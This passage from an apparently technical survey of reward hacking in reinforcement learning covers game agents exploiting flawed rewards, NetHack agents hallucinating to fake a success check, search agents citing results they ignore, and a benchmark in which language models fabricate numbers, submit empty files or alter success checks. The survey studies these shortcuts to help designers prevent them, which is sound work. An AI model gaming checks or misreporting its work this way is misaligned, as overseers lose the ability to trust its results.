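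In an evenly matched battle, a team that hands over to the built-in AI should win about half the time, because the same program controls the enemy. An untrained team wins far less often, and to improve it has to learn both to handle each unit and to coordinate the team. Running away to the boundary, where the built-in AI takes over, is much easier to learn. Removing the rewards for damage and kills means agents are no longer rewarded for attacking regenerated shields, but it did not close the gap in win rates between the built-in AI and an untrained team. The researchers fixed the environment by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

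The environment can also be a neural network. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress images from the video game Doom and another to predict how the game would continue. They then used the evolutionary method CMA-ES to train a small controller entirely inside this predicted game, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller found ways to move that sometimes kept the monsters from shooting, and others that could make a fireball disappear as it formed.

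These movements don't work in the real game. The controller had access to the predicting network's internal state, which made it easier to find movements whose results the network predicted badly. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy usually leads to situations unlike the training data, where the predictions are wrong.

Searching through many policies makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in the real game, and the model misjudges each one's score by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the policy with the highest predicted score will look about 25 points better than it is. With 10,000 policies, the gap is nearly 39 points. A designer can detect the error by testing the controller in the real game, and could use the test data to correct the model.

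Krakovna and colleagues describe another simulated example, in which a walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that such cases matter outside simulators because they stem from a false assumption about the environment. For example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

A search can also exploit a physical environment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They had removed the capacitors that normally set the timing. Their score gave some credit for any measurable output, even noise, so that the search had somewhere to start. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver, amplifying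 signals from nearby computers that happened to look steady during the two milliseconds the test measured. Measuring for longer, or in a shielded room, would have made the shortcut harder to find.

### Telling a hack from a failure to learn

An agent that does the wrong thing may have optimised a bad reward or failed to optimise a good one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates both with a teaching program in which students can change the rewards and watch an agent learn. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid. Reaching the goal takes at least 8 steps and earns 10, and every earlier step carries a penalty of 0.1. Two pits, each 4 steps from the start, end the episode with a penalty of 10. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

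Now suppose a student changes the pit's penalty to a reward R. The best returns from the start are

- goal: 0.95⁷ · 10 − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38
- pit: 0.95³ · R − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285

The two are equal when R is about 7.774. Below that, the best policy goes to the goal, and above it, the best policy goes to a pit. Jueng trained Q-learning agents on one reward from each side of the threshold, with ten runs each:

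| Reward for the pit | Return from pit | Return from goal | Best policy | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit in all 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit in all 10 runs |

The agents behaved the same way in both cases, but only the pit worth 20 was the best choice under the stated reward. When the pit was worth 5, the agents failed to explore. They found a pit first because it was closer than the goal, and the estimated value of moving towards it rose. They then usually headed for a pit, and falling in ended the episode before they could reach the goal. Every training episode ended this way, even though the agents chose a random action 30% of the time. Jueng admits to first mistaking this for reward hacking.

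The two problems need different repairs. With a pit worth 5, the designer could keep the reward and make the agent explore more, for example by starting some episodes near the goal. If the pit is worth 20, the designer has to change the reward, because more exploration would only strengthen the agent's preference for the pit.

A computer can calculate the best policy exactly for a grid of 25 squares. This is impractical for a game like CoastRunners, but a designer can still record an example of the intended behaviour and compare its stated reward with the agent's. If the example scores higher, the agent has not found the best policy. If it scores lower, the reward favours the shortcut over at least that example. CoastRunners is a clear case of the second kind, because the agent outscored human players. Metoyer's agents with the reset action were closer to the first kind, like the pit worth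 5, because solving the task would have earned them more.

In some of the other cases, it is less clear that the shortcut earned the most reward. Whidden said that rewards from the animations were much easier to collect than rewards for going on to the next town, but they didn't necessarily add up to more. Over a long enough episode, an agent that explored the whole map might have collected more new screens. The NetHack agents that camped may have done the best they could with their abilities and still have scored less than an expert who went deeper. In StarCraft, a well-trained team that won nearly every battle would have earned more than the agents that left the control area and relied on the built-in AI.

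Jueng's criterion, that a hack must be optimal for the stated reward, would therefore exclude some behaviour that researchers usually call reward hacking. The criterion helps a designer choose a repair, but few agents outside small grid worlds reach an optimal policy. The designer also needs to know which policy training is likely to find, because an easy shortcut with a moderate reward can keep an agent from discovering a harder solution with a higher reward. The designer may then have to repair both the reward and the exploration.

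The StarCraft example also shows why a rising reward does not rule out a hack. A designer has to check the agent's behaviour to see whether it fails the intended objective, and compare the rewards for alternative behaviours to see why.

### How reliable are the cases?

Most of these accounts come from collections of surprising behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. Dharna and colleagues published 26, representing the work of more than 100 researchers. The collections overlap, and Victoria Krakovna worked on both, so a case that appears in both, such as CoastRunners, does not count as confirmed twice.

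Dharna and colleagues acknowledged in their call for contributions that researchers usually pass such stories on by word of mouth, so nobody knows how true they are. They sought firsthand accounts. They count 16 of the 26 stories as new, mostly told by the scientists involved, and took the other 10 from interviews, papers and other public sources. They sometimes contacted the people involved to clarify details. They kept the researchers' words separate from their own commentary, listed the source of each account, and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final publication.

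This should catch many errors introduced in retelling, but it can't replace training logs or a repeated experiment. The account of the shield exploit, for example, omits how many training runs showed the behaviour and how much extra reward it earned. Some details are also inconsistent. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as one of the Atari games in a standard research collection, while OpenAI reported using its own software, Universe. Dharna and colleagues also write that the StarCraft agents left the control area after the shield exploit had been patched, although Foerster places this in the first experiments without shaping rewards. Neither discrepancy affects the explanation of why the shortcut earned reward.

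A more serious limit is that people selected the cases because they were surprising. The call asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe, and the organisers approached some researchers they thought had a good one. Nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Sixty cases would be a rate of 6% among 1,000 training projects, but 0.006% among a million. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases show that it has occurred with many kinds of algorithm and environment, but not how often a designer should expect it.

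These cases are better evidence of what causes shortcuts than of how common they are. Anyone who knows the rules can work out why the behaviour earned reward in CoastRunners, the shield exploit and the pits. Jueng's agents reached the pit in every run. A designer can check a new reward for the same weaknesses without knowing how common they are, for example by looking for points that an agent can earn again after losing progress.

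The selection can also make shortcuts look rarer than they are, because a collection includes only those that somebody noticed. The StarCraft researchers noticed theirs by looking at the agents' behaviour. If they had looked only at the rising reward, they would have recorded the experiment as a success.

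## Do human data and stronger learners prevent shortcuts?

An agent can only learn to repeat behaviour it has tried. Two agents with the same stated reward may therefore behave differently because one began by trying the intended behaviour more often. Developers can shape this starting behaviour by first training the agent to imitate people. They can also use a language model's general knowledge to decide which intermediate steps to reward. Both approaches make agents more competent, but that competence can also let them find shortcuts they would otherwise have missed.

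### How starting habits affect learning

Suppose an agent does one of three things in each episode. It can take a shortcut that pays 1, follow the intended course and earn 10, or wander about and earn nothing. Its policy gives each behaviour a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the scores directly, and on average it changes a behaviour's score in proportion to

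(how often the agent tries it) × (what it pays − the agent's average reward)

| Starting habits | Behaviour | How often tried | Pays | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | Shortcut | 1% | 1 | 0.0099 |
| No human data | Intended course | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0010 |
| Human data | Shortcut | 1% | 1 | 0.0094 |
| Human data | Intended course | 0.5% | 10 | 0.0497 |

Without human data, training reinforces the shortcut about ten times as strongly as the intended course, even though the intended course earns ten times the reward. If imitating people leads the agent to try the intended course in 0.5% of episodes, training reinforces it about five times as strongly as the shortcut. Training reinforces the two equally when the agent tries the intended course in about 0.1% of episodes.

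A shortcut's early lead can be hard to reverse. If the agent comes to take the shortcut in 99% of episodes and everything else becomes proportionally rarer, it goes from following the intended course in one episode in 10,000 to about one in a million.

A behavioural prior of this kind does not change the stated reward. The intended course was the best policy with or without human data, and the prior only made it easier to find. If the shortcut's reward were 20, the shortcut would be the best policy, and the prior would at most delay the agent's discovery of it. Human data can also make the shortcut more common. If the agent takes the intended course in 0.5% of episodes, the advantage disappears once it takes the shortcut in about 5.5%.

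### Learning Minecraft from videos

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent used a mouse and keyboard like a human player, and its goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. Even collecting one log of wood takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

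The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed, so Baker and colleagues hired people to play while a program recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned from those labels to predict each action from the earlier frames alone. Trained without any reward, the second network made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players.

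Reinforcement learning came next. The agent earned rewards for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe, up to a fixed quantity of each. Everything up to an iron pickaxe was worth 24 in total, while rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit. Baker and colleagues compared three starting points, with one training run for each:

| Starting point | Reward after training | Furthest progress |
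|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Almost none | Sticks, occasionally, from breaking leaves |
| Broad video model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Broad model with further training on early-game videos | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

People with the same goal made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 57%. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes.

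Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference between the two video models to a shortcut. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the broad model learned to collect phantom items, including crafting tables, and so lacked the real table it needed for a pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game model did not learn this shortcut. The researchers hypothesize that it had stronger habits of making and using real tools.

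Dharna and colleagues also write that the broad model failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. This conflicts with the original paper, in which an agent trained from the same model mined iron ore, which requires a real pickaxe. The items up to iron ore, without coal and torches, are worth 12, consistent with the reported reward of about 13. Baker and colleagues say the agent got no further because the broad model was very unlikely to attempt smelting. The glitch may have affected only part of the training or a different run, so it is weak evidence about why the final scores differed.

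An agent that can use a real table gives up later rewards by exploiting the glitch. At a skilled player's pace, a wooden pickaxe comes 420 actions after the table and stone tools come 1,820 actions after it. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Baker and colleagues used, rewards of 1 for each pickaxe are together worth 0.66 + 0.16 = 0.82 when the player makes the table. An agent that can take these steps only one time in 20 should expect about 0.04, so it gains almost nothing by making a real table instead of a phantom one. This would explain why a more skilled agent abandons the glitch even if it finds the glitch again.

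The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so training on them again showed the model no new behaviour. It still made crafting tables 2.5 times as often afterwards, much as in the example with three behaviours. Further training on recordings of people building houses raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, but in preliminary tests the resulting model was a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than the one trained further on early-game videos.

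Baker and colleagues also penalised the agent for drifting from its starting model. The penalty was proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the starting model presses a certain key 1% of the time and the agent comes to press it 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.64. At 99%, it is 4.5. Without this penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, probably because the agent lost skills such as making a pickaxe before it could use them.

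The weight of the penalty for departing from human play halved about every 1,400 rounds of training. Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to be able to maximise its reward eventually, however differently from people it ended up playing. Any protection the penalty gives against a high-reward shortcut is therefore temporary. A constant penalty would protect for longer, but it would also hold the agent back wherever people play badly.

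### A better explorer finds a new shortcut

In NetHack, a more competent agent found a shortcut that weaker ones had missed. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave it an intrinsic reward based on the judgements of Llama 2, a language model. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. A smaller network then learned to give each message a number r, so that

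probability of preferring message 1 = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If r₁ is 2 higher than r₂, this probability is 88%. Klissarov and colleagues set the reward to zero for messages in the lower half of the ranking. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. A reward of 1 for a message's first appearance falls to 1/8 for the second and 1/27 for the third, so all the repeats together add no more than about 0.2. Without this division, agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured trying to use armour and weapons, but the agents had no action for doing so.

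With the division in place, an agent trained only on the language model's judgements achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also played more like people do. The score gives players an incentive to kill their pet, and the agent trained on the score did so in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences did so in 33.4%, although this varied widely between runs.

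A harder test was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues combined the intrinsic reward with a reward for standing next to the Oracle. The agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes according to their 2023 paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But the researchers watched the agent play and saw that it almost never left the first level.

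Instead of finding the Oracle, the agent waited for a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations. It killed the mould, ate it and then looked for another monster. While a player is hallucinating, NetHack draws monsters as other characters. If the agent survived long enough beside the monster without attacking, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success read the screen, so it counted this as finding the Oracle.

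The shortcut took considerable skill, because the agent had to survive thousands of turns before it met a yellow mould. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle never found the shortcut. The intrinsic reward taught the agent to fight and survive. It may also have helped more directly, because two of the messages it rewarded most were prompts for the player to choose whether to eat a corpse.

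Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because two rewards that each led to acceptable behaviour on their own led to a hack when combined. But the reward for finding the Oracle was flawed from the start, and an agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was too weak to collect it. With the weights they used, the agent received 500 for a success and 0.1 for a new message rated one standard deviation above average. The incentive to hallucinate therefore came from the task reward, and the language model's reward helped the agent to reach that state.

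Small changes in the intrinsic reward also affected which solution the agent found. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. Rewording is hardly a dependable safeguard, since nobody could have predicted from the two sets of instructions which one would lead to the hack. A more direct fix was to count a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent could still solve this version, but less often, which suggests that hallucinating had been easier.

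### When greater ability makes the outcome worse

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the effect of ability more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, or proxies, in four simulations (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid). For each proxy, they also wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended objective. They varied the agents' ability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy.

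More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once agents passed a certain ability level, because they switched strategies. One such case involved self-driving cars where a side road joined a motorway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the side road and block the cars behind them, so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast.

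An agent rewarded for average speed can score higher by blocking a side road, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 90 cars on the motorway and 10 on the side road. If they merge, everyone travels at 20 metres per second. If the side road stays blocked, the motorway cars travel at 25 and the others at 0, which raises the average to 22.5, but ten cars never arrive. A less capable agent might never manage to block the road at the right moment, and so would score better on the intended objective.

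Motif's hallucinating agent fits this pattern, although Klissarov and colleagues compared different training methods rather than varying one ability at a time. They did vary the size of the language model in a simpler task, reaching the third level of the dungeon, and found that larger models led to higher success rates. They did not report whether size affected the hallucination shortcut.

The pattern did not hold for the Minecraft agents because the intended behaviour eventually earned much more reward than the glitch, so a more skilled agent had more reason to play properly. Greater ability is harmful when only a skilled agent can carry out the shortcut, and the shortcut earns more reward than the intended behaviour or the same reward for less effort. A designer who tests a reward on a weak agent will not see such a shortcut, and may conclude that the reward is safe.

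### Making robots move like people

Human data can also limit how a robot moves while it pursues its reward. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this on a simulated humanoid robot. One was *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a 2021 method in which a second network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recordings of people. The robot earns extra reward when that network rates its movements as human-like. The stated reward therefore always includes a preference for human-like movement, which the designer has to balance against the task.

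Their own system, SoccerBot, builds the human data into the robot's controls instead. Shao and colleagues collected about 2.5 hours of human soccer movements that the robot could physically reproduce, and trained a controller to imitate them. They then compressed the controller into a decoder, which converts a short code into target positions for the robot's 29 joints. Another network suggests a suitable code for the robot's current posture. The soccer policy can only adjust this suggestion:

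code = suggested code + α · adjustment

A penalty discourages large adjustments, so the robot explores movements close to those in the recordings. These are the success rates for three skills, where trapping means stopping an incoming ball, together with a statistical measure of distance from human movement (lower is more human-like):

| Method | Kicking | Dribbling | Trapping | Distance from training clips | Distance from new clips |
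|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 94% | 0% | 95% | 0.328 | 0.575 |
| AMP | 87% | 46% | 23% | 0.170 | 0.308 |
| SoccerBot | 97% | 90% | 83% | 0.226 | 0.554 |
| SoccerBot without suggested code | 94% | 89% | 94% | 0.234 | 0.582 |

Human data made the biggest difference to dribbling, which the robot never learned without it. Shao and colleagues don't describe what the robot did instead, but the ball's speed was off by almost 100%, so the ball probably hardly moved. The reward gave up to 2 points per step for keeping the ball 40 cm in front of the robot, and up to 10 more for moving the ball and the robot at the right speed. The robot could therefore have earned some reward by standing behind a still ball, but dribbling well would have earned more. If it did stand there, the human data helped it learn a better policy under the same reward.

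The robot trained without human data trapped passes better than SoccerBot, which tended to block fast ones with an outstretched leg, so the ball bounced away. AMP came closest to human movement but failed at most traps and more than half of its dribbles. SoccerBot's movement was clearly closer to the clips it had trained on than that of the robot without human data. On clips that none of the methods had used, its advantage was only 0.554 against 0.575, so the evidence that it moves like a human is weak beyond its own training data.

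A motion prior constrains how a robot moves, but the stated reward still determines what it uses those movements for, so the prior would make only some of the earlier shortcuts unlikely. It would discourage rolling to the ball and knocking it in with a leg, as Haarnoja and colleagues' robot did, because few soccer recordings contain such movement. But the same team's later agent, which got up and then stood still, would look human, and so would a robot that tapped the ball repeatedly to collect a contact reward.

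### Rewards and potentials from foundation models

Language models can also write the reward. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and asks it to write reward functions in code. The system trains an agent with each one and reports the results to GPT-4, which then improves the code. Across 29 simulated environments, these rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, applies the method to real robots and includes safety instructions in the prompt.

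Eureka carries out the search for a good reward that Singh and colleagues proposed, but uses a language model to suggest the candidates. It still needs a separate measure of success to choose between them, and it rejects a shortcut only if the shortcut does badly on that measure. If the measure had been NetHack's check for the Oracle, Eureka would have favoured a reward that led the agent's character to hallucinate. The reward code is readable, so a designer can at least look for mistakes such as a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.

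*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison, led by Martin Klissarov, of several ways to get rewards from language models. Rewards written as code matched the task better than rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal, but they required a useful symbolic description of the environment. Rewards learned from the model's preferences, as in Motif, worked best, although they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

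Müller and Kudenko's own method keeps these preferences but changes how they enter the reward. During training, a vision-language model compares pairs of images of a robot arm and labels which is closer to the goal. The method trains a network to learn a rating from these labels and uses the rating as a potential function. Errors in the labels can then slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

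Suppose the gripper hides a closed drawer from the camera, and the network mistakenly rates this view 0.9 and the open drawer −0.3. The task reward is 1 for each step the drawer is open. If the designer adds the ratings directly to the reward, the arm earns 0.9 per step for hiding the drawer and 0.7 for keeping it open. If the designer instead uses the ratings as potentials, with γ = 0.99, the arm earns −0.009 per step for staying in the hidden position and 1.003 for keeping the drawer open.

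The errors were common, partly because Müller and Kudenko chose small models to save computing time. Across seven tasks, the models judged between 48% and 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same side. One model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever the pictures showed. Even so, agents with the learned potential outperformed those with the task reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the judgements were no better than chance.

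For comparison, Müller and Kudenko tested RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that uses such ratings directly as a reward, and added the task reward to it. It helped about as much as the potential in two of five tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. They attribute the interference to mistaken judgements that rewarded the wrong behaviour. They measured the agents' task reward but did not analyse their behaviour, so some of these failures may have been ordinary learning problems rather than reward hacking.

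A separate test replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents still learned to open a door when every answer was wrong, but they started slowly. The answers clearly sped up learning only when at least about 60% of them were right. The method recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the potential changes, so that each training sample uses a single version of the potential.

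The protection depends on having a correct task reward. In these experiments, the simulator tracked the exact position of the drawer or door, so the agent could not earn the task reward by hiding it. The check for the Oracle had no such safeguard. If Klissarov and colleagues had turned Llama 2's preferences into a potential, the difference in return between hallucinating and finding the real Oracle would have been the same as under the task reward alone.

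## What happens when language models are rewarded for intermediate steps?

In the NetHack experiments, a language model supplied part of the reward. A language model can also be the agent. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the response is complete. In the coding tasks in *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a programming problem and writes a Python program. Another program runs it on test cases and computes the reward. For other tasks, developers compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known one, scoring it with a reward model, or applying simple rules.

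Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If one response in eight passes the tests and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the successful response is 0.875 above it and the others are 0.125 below. Training makes every token of the successful response more likely and every token of the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model can't learn from the comparison.

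As with the mug-shelving arm, success may be rare and credit hard to assign. A false start that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Developers therefore add rewards for other features of the response:

| Rewarded feature | Intended effect | Cheap way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as reasoning between set tags | A program can find the answer | Empty reasoning between the tags |
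| Length | More thorough work, or less waste | Padding, or leaving out necessary steps |
| Single reasoning steps | Earlier and more precise feedback | Many trivial steps, or one safe one |
| Tool calls | Answers based on outside information | Calls whose results the model ignores |
| Citations | Claims that a reader can check | Real references that do not support the claim |

A format reward can be fairly safe. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) gave their models 1 point for correct tags and another 4 if the program also passed its tests. A response can earn the formatting point only once, and a correctly formatted solution earns five times as much as formatting alone. The format reward also loses its influence without anyone having to phase it out. Once every response in a group has the right tags, the reward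 adds 1 to each score and to the group average, so the differences between them stay the same.

### Calling tools without using them

A tool call, such as a search, is the closest parallel to touching the mug. The agent has to search before it can use the results, and a program can easily check that it searched, but a search can be useless, just as a touch can.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources over several steps. Such agents usually train on

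R = λ · (format score) + (1 − λ) · (answer score)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The format score checks that the tags and tool calls are well formed, and the answer score checks the final answer. Neither depends on what the agent does with the search results. An agent that remembers or guesses the answer can add a search for show and still get full marks.

Ma and colleagues call it *tool-call hacking* when an agent earns a high reward although its reasoning does not depend on what its tools return. They describe two signs: the agent relies on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls whatever the question, or its reasoning stays the same when someone changes the search results. In one test, they replaced the results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with the usual rewards, still wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. They say this was typical,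 but they show only one shortened example and don't report how often it happened.

The parallel with contact rewards is not exact. Ma and colleagues write that the usual rewards mainly reward calling tools, but the formula has no term that grows with the number of calls. So an agent can't profit from searching repeatedly, the way the soccer agent profited from vibrating against the ball. The weakness is that the agent doesn't have to use the results.

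Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, gives every search result an identifier. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the ones it means. The reward is the average of three scores:

- The citation score is 1 for a step whose statement is well formed, consistent and refers only to real results, and −1 otherwise. The program averages it over the steps.
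- The evidence score tests one step by altering the results. If the agent called them helpful, the program swaps the cited text for something off-topic and measures how far the model's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent called them unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
- The answer score combines correctness with how well the cited text supports the answer, as judged by another language model. Support counts for more at first, and the weight moves to correctness as the agent's accuracy improves.

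The evidence score matters most here, because an agent can fake a citation as easily as a search. However, the score tests whether the agent's judgement of the results depends on their content, not whether its answer does. An agent could learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory, as long as the passages agreed with its answer.

The new reward also encourages the agent to search even when it already knows the answer. Suppose the evidence score is 0.7 and it is late in training, when almost all the weight in the answer score is on correctness. A correct answer with perfect citations earns (1 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.90, and a wrong answer with perfect citations earns 0.57. A correct answer without any search earns 0.33, because it gets no credit for citations or evidence. The best policy is still to answer correctly and cite sources.

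To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher with the same tools. A language model graded the answers, and Proof-of-Use scored higher on all seven sets of general questions, by about 7 points out of 100 on average. The largest gain was on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 67.4 to 78.0. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's score only from 45.6 to 43.9.

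The retrained DeepResearcher made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages, while Proof-of-Use spread its calls more evenly. Ma and colleagues interpret the imbalance as severe tool-call hacking, but it could also mean that web search was usually enough or that the agent had not explored the other tools. They didn't count how often either agent ignored the results of its calls, so the evidence that Proof-of-Use gives better answers is stronger than the evidence that it hacks less. Proof-of-Use began by imitating selected GPT-5 transcripts, which may have given its later training a better start, although after imitation alone it scored only 41.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

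### Scoring each step of reasoning

A *process reward model* scores the steps of a solution, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one possible reward for step t:

rₜ = log(estimated probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the steps so far)

It warns that a model trained on such scores may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

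How the trainer combines the step scores also affects what the model learns. If the trainer adds up the logarithms of the steps' probabilities of being correct, every uncertain step lowers the total, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct score 10 · ln 0.9 = −1.05, while a single step that is 50% likely to be correct scores −0.69, so the model would gain by combining its work into one doubtful step. If the trainer added up the probabilities themselves, the ten steps would score 9 and the single step 0.5, so the model would gain by adding trivial steps.

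Researchers have observed both failures in training. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the solution. The number of steps and the reward both kept rising during training. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, for an average of 0.75. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.95 and the reward by 0.08 without fixing the error. With another reward that had no penalty on the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

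*Stop Summation* (2025) traces a similar collapse to one way of comparing a response with its group, which is to subtract the other responses' average process reward at every step. The paper's own method avoids this. A response with more steps loses more, so in training the model learned to write a single very long step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately. The paper recommends adding a reward based on known correct answers, but a run with that addition and doubled process rewards still collapsed after 365 training steps.

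In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with process scores as the only reward. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. They used two process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork estimates the chance of eventual success, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. Qwen looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step.

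| Process reward model | Reward during training | Correct answers | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but faulty reasoning |
| Qwen | Up to 1.0 within 100 training steps | 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

With Qwen, the reward is the minimum of the step scores, so further steps can lower it but never raise it. Trivial steps therefore earn nothing, but neither does solving the problem, and a sentence without any mathematics contains no error to penalize. Qwen's scores also depended little on the problem itself. In a separate test, deleting the question lowered them by only 0.07 on average.

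Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. They had another model reword the trained model's solutions to the following year's competition problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the share of correct answers on the training problems hardly changed.

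In an earlier test with a larger version of Skywork, rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores by less than 0.1 in most cases. A reward model can therefore seem insensitive to style until a policy trains against it. However, the small model trained in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few good solutions to reinforce. A stronger model, or one that also trained on correct answers, might have done better.

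An estimate of the chance of success is a natural potential function. If the trainer rewarded the change in Skywork's estimate at each step, with γ = 1, the total would be the last estimate minus the first. Because the first estimate is the same for all responses to a problem, this total would rank them exactly as Tiwari and colleagues' reward did. Shaping theory suggests that two things were missing, a final potential of zero and a reward for a correct answer. Without them, the model had an incentive to end with a high estimate, similar to that of the agent that fell off the ledge to collect a high final potential.

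Setting the final potential to zero and adding a reward for correct answers would restore the guarantee. But the shaping rewards would then add up to the same total for every response, so they wouldn't help an algorithm that only compares totals. The algorithm would have to credit individual steps to benefit from them.

Another option is to make the process reward conditional, as ContactExplorer does with its reward for moving objects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code. Plausible reasoning then can't make up for a program that doesn't work, though a bad program can still pass a flawed test.

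### How often agents exploit their checks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often fully trained models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The models could run commands, write Python, and read and write files. The tasks were to process data, investigate computer logs, speed up a program and reconstruct missing records, each in six steps. The instructions did not mention exploits or monitoring. One program checked the results, and another searched each run's record for shortcuts such as faking an intermediate file, reading an answer left nearby or changing the code that measures success.

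In one data task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a predictor and report the predictor's accuracy. The check only looked for certain numbers and a file for the predictor, so the model made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Skipping or faking required steps in this way was the most common shortcut, making up 31% of the exploits.

Thaman tested 13 models. These are the exploit rates for nine of them, on the standard tasks and on harder versions with the same opportunities to cheat:

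| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
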